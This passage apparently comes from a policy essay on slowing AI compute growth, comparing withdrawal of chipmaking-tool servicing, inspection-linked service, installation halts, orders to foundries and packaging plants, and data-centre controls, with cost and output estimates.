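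After repeated refusals of service, fabs would also learn to manage without the vendor, as YMTC has largely done with its American tools. Short refusals might be the worst kind, because a fab could practise its own repairs and then call the vendor back to correct its mistakes. This would weaken the brake less in China, where chipmakers already expect to lose service, than in Taiwan or South Korea. TSMC, for example, has had little reason to prepare for losing ASML's service, but would have more reason to do so under a licence requirement.

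### Service in return for inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a model for a more predictable arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that don't comply with international safeguards, which include inspections. The paper proposes a similar rule for large shipments of advanced AI chips. Governments could extend the rule to servicing, so that a fab would keep its access to the vendor's engineers and spare parts as long as inspectors could confirm what it was making.

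An international inspectorate would report violations, and the vendors' governments would then suspend service. The agreement would list the violations in advance. They might include turning inspectors away, exceeding a limit on AI chips or delivering the chips to an undeclared data centre. Fab operators would therefore know how to avoid a suspension, which they would not under discretionary licensing.

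*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews as ways to monitor a fab. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But packaging plants add the memory after the processor has left the foundry, so inspectors at the foundry would need to examine chip designs or masks, and others would need to watch the packaging plants.

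Vendors could help check a foundry's declared output by counting exposures. Suppose a foundry declares 25,000 finished wafers in a month, each with 20 EUV exposures, for a total of 500,000. If its scanners recorded 650,000, it would have to explain the other 150,000, which is enough for 7,500 more wafers. Test wafers and rework would account for some of the gap. The count would not reveal an AI chip that the foundry had declared as a phone chip, so inspectors would still need the designs.

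A compliant fab could keep making ordinary chips and a permitted number of AI chips. This is the main advantage over withdrawing service altogether, which would reduce the supply of chips for phones and cars as well as data centres. But if the fab broke the rules and lost its service, its customers for ordinary chips would suffer too.

A fab that was planning to cheat would stockpile parts first. To prevent this, inspectors could limit how many spare parts a fab holds, and vendors could deliver a new part only in exchange for a worn one. ASML already takes back and reuses many of its parts, so this would build on existing practice. It wouldn't stop a fab from getting copies or second-hand parts elsewhere. Fabs also have legitimate reasons to keep some spares, since a scanner can sit idle while they wait for a part. Even so, cutting a fab's reserve from six months of parts to one would give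 other governments five more months of effective pressure.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it is hard to design shared export controls that still work against a country that later abandons the agreement. Control over servicing would help somewhat, because that country would still need the vendors' engineers and parts after it left. But its fabs might run almost normally for months without them. The threat of losing service would therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a government that hoped to make chips for many years than to one that needed only enough for a single large AI project.

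Service could resume once inspectors had returned and accounted for the chips made in their absence. If those chips had disappeared, restoring service might reward the violation. The agreement would need to specify whether the fab had to hand over those chips, or a similar number of others, before service resumed.

### A halt to installations and upgrades

Governments could instead let vendors maintain every existing tool but forbid them to install new ones or make old ones faster. The countries that host the vendors and the main fabs would decide together. They could agree to act on a set date, or if AI systems passed a particular test of dangerous capabilities.

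Installations are easy to monitor. An EUV scanner arrives in dozens of containers, ASML sells fewer than 50 a year, and satellite images can show new fabs under construction. Upgrades are harder to monitor because some are mainly software and vendors improve the replacement parts used in ordinary repairs. A practical rule might freeze each tool's rated speed and accuracy and let inspectors check its logs for compliance.

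Leaving upgrades out would create a large loophole. If ASML raised the speed of 100 scanners from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, it would add as much capacity as 44 more machines at the old speed, which is nearly a year's production of EUV scanners. Upgrades that large may be rare, but many small ones could have the same effect.

The halt would take longer to affect AI than the other designs would, perhaps 18 months by the earlier estimate if it covered only EUV scanners. Vendors could reverse it within months by resuming deliveries and installations, but only if they had kept their assembly staff and suppliers.

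Halting all machine sales would cost ASML about €13 billion a year in gross profit, based on its 2025 machine sales of €24.5 billion and its gross margin of 53 percent. If other vendors have similar margins, a halt across the industry would cost roughly $70 billion a year in gross profit. Exempting tools for older chips would reduce these losses.

Governments could pay some of the cost. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1933 American law that used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less, and suggest a similar mix for chipmakers. Paying vendors would also keep their engineers and suppliers available for when installations restart. Another advantage of halting installations rather than cutting off service is that vendors would keep working in existing fabs, so chipmakers would have less reason to learn to do without them.

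### A pause agreed by five governments

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea agree at the end of 2026 to stop the growth of AI compute. These countries host the five largest toolmakers and the headquarters of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the last three are the only firms that produce high-bandwidth memory, though a Chinese company has reportedly begun trial production.

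In the first weeks, the vendors' governments would stop issuing export licences for new tools. Taiwan and South Korea would also need to issue domestic orders against installation, because a local engineer who installs a tool already in the country doesn't export anything. If ASML delivers 48 EUV scanners a year and each takes five months to install, up to 20 might be partly installed at that point. Finishing them would enlarge the fleet by about 6 percent, so the agreement should specify whether engineers may do so.

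The governments could then choose among several measures. The table shows estimates of how much AI compute the world would add under each, starting from a stock of 57 million H100e. The estimates use the half-life model, with output halving every 12 months once the tools begin to fail.

| Measure | Added in 2027 (million H100e) | Added in 2028 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 90 | 223 |
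| No new installations or upgrades | 49 to 90 | 49 to 223 |
| Service withdrawn, no reserves | 35 | 18 |
| Service withdrawn, nine months of spares and unsold chips | 48 | 30 |
| Foundries start no new AI wafers | Up to about 25 | 0 |
| Packaging plants stop making AI chips too | Close to 0 | 0 |

Estimates for a halt to installations range from no further growth in output to no effect. The estimate for foundries assumes they take up to six months to finish wafers already in production. The rows after the first exclude China's own output, which is too small to change the comparison.

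With nine months of reserves, withdrawing service would leave 2027 output only about 2 percent below the rate at the start of the year. Most of the apparent benefit would come from stopping growth. The governments could do much better by ordering the foundries and packaging plants in their own countries to stop making AI chips. If the countries that host the main fabs are willing to join, a service cut-off is too slow and indirect to be their main measure.

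An order to the fabs would also spare ordinary chips, whereas a service cut-off would probably cause shortages for buyers of phones and cars before it affected AI companies. Such shortages can last a long time. Gwern cites the Thai floods of 2011, which struck a hub with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. The storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its earlier level, although mergers among the manufacturers may also have kept prices high.

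Servicing would be more useful for holding the agreement together. If a new government in Taiwan let TSMC resume making AI chips in July 2027, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could suspend service, but TSMC would have spare parts and highly skilled engineers, and might produce chips almost normally into 2028. South Korea and the United States could act faster by withholding high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes the processors but not the memory packaged with them, so it could continue only until existing stocks ran out. The threat to end service would matter only if Taiwan found memory elsewhere or intended to stay outside the agreement for years.

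China poses a different problem because its fabs are outside the agreement, and it could catch up if the pause lasted long enough. Gwern doubted that China would join such a plan, since its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. Scher and colleagues think China might agree if its leaders came to see the danger.

The five governments could make an agreement more attractive to China by offering to let ASML maintain its scanners in Chinese fabs that accepted inspection. That offer would have little appeal if they had already ended service and China had learned to replace it. A ban intended to weaken China's chip industry now could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach.

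When the pause ended, foundries that had switched to other products could start AI wafers immediately and deliver chips within about six months. Foundries that had spent a year without vendor service would first have to repair their tools, and their engineers might have found substitutes for that service that they preferred to keep.

### Control of finished chips and data centres

Controls on data centres would take effect sooner than any measure that depends on servicing, and they would cover chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would require countries to move every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100e into monitored facilities within 120 days. They think governments could locate the largest data centres in days or weeks. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable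 in the worst case, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one place.

The main difficulty is finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so a government with access to sales records and informants could find many more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

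Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because they come from so few factories. If inspectors followed every new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden chips only once. Governments could use control over servicing to give fabs a reason to admit the inspectors. But to stop a dangerous AI system within weeks, governments would have to act at the data centre.
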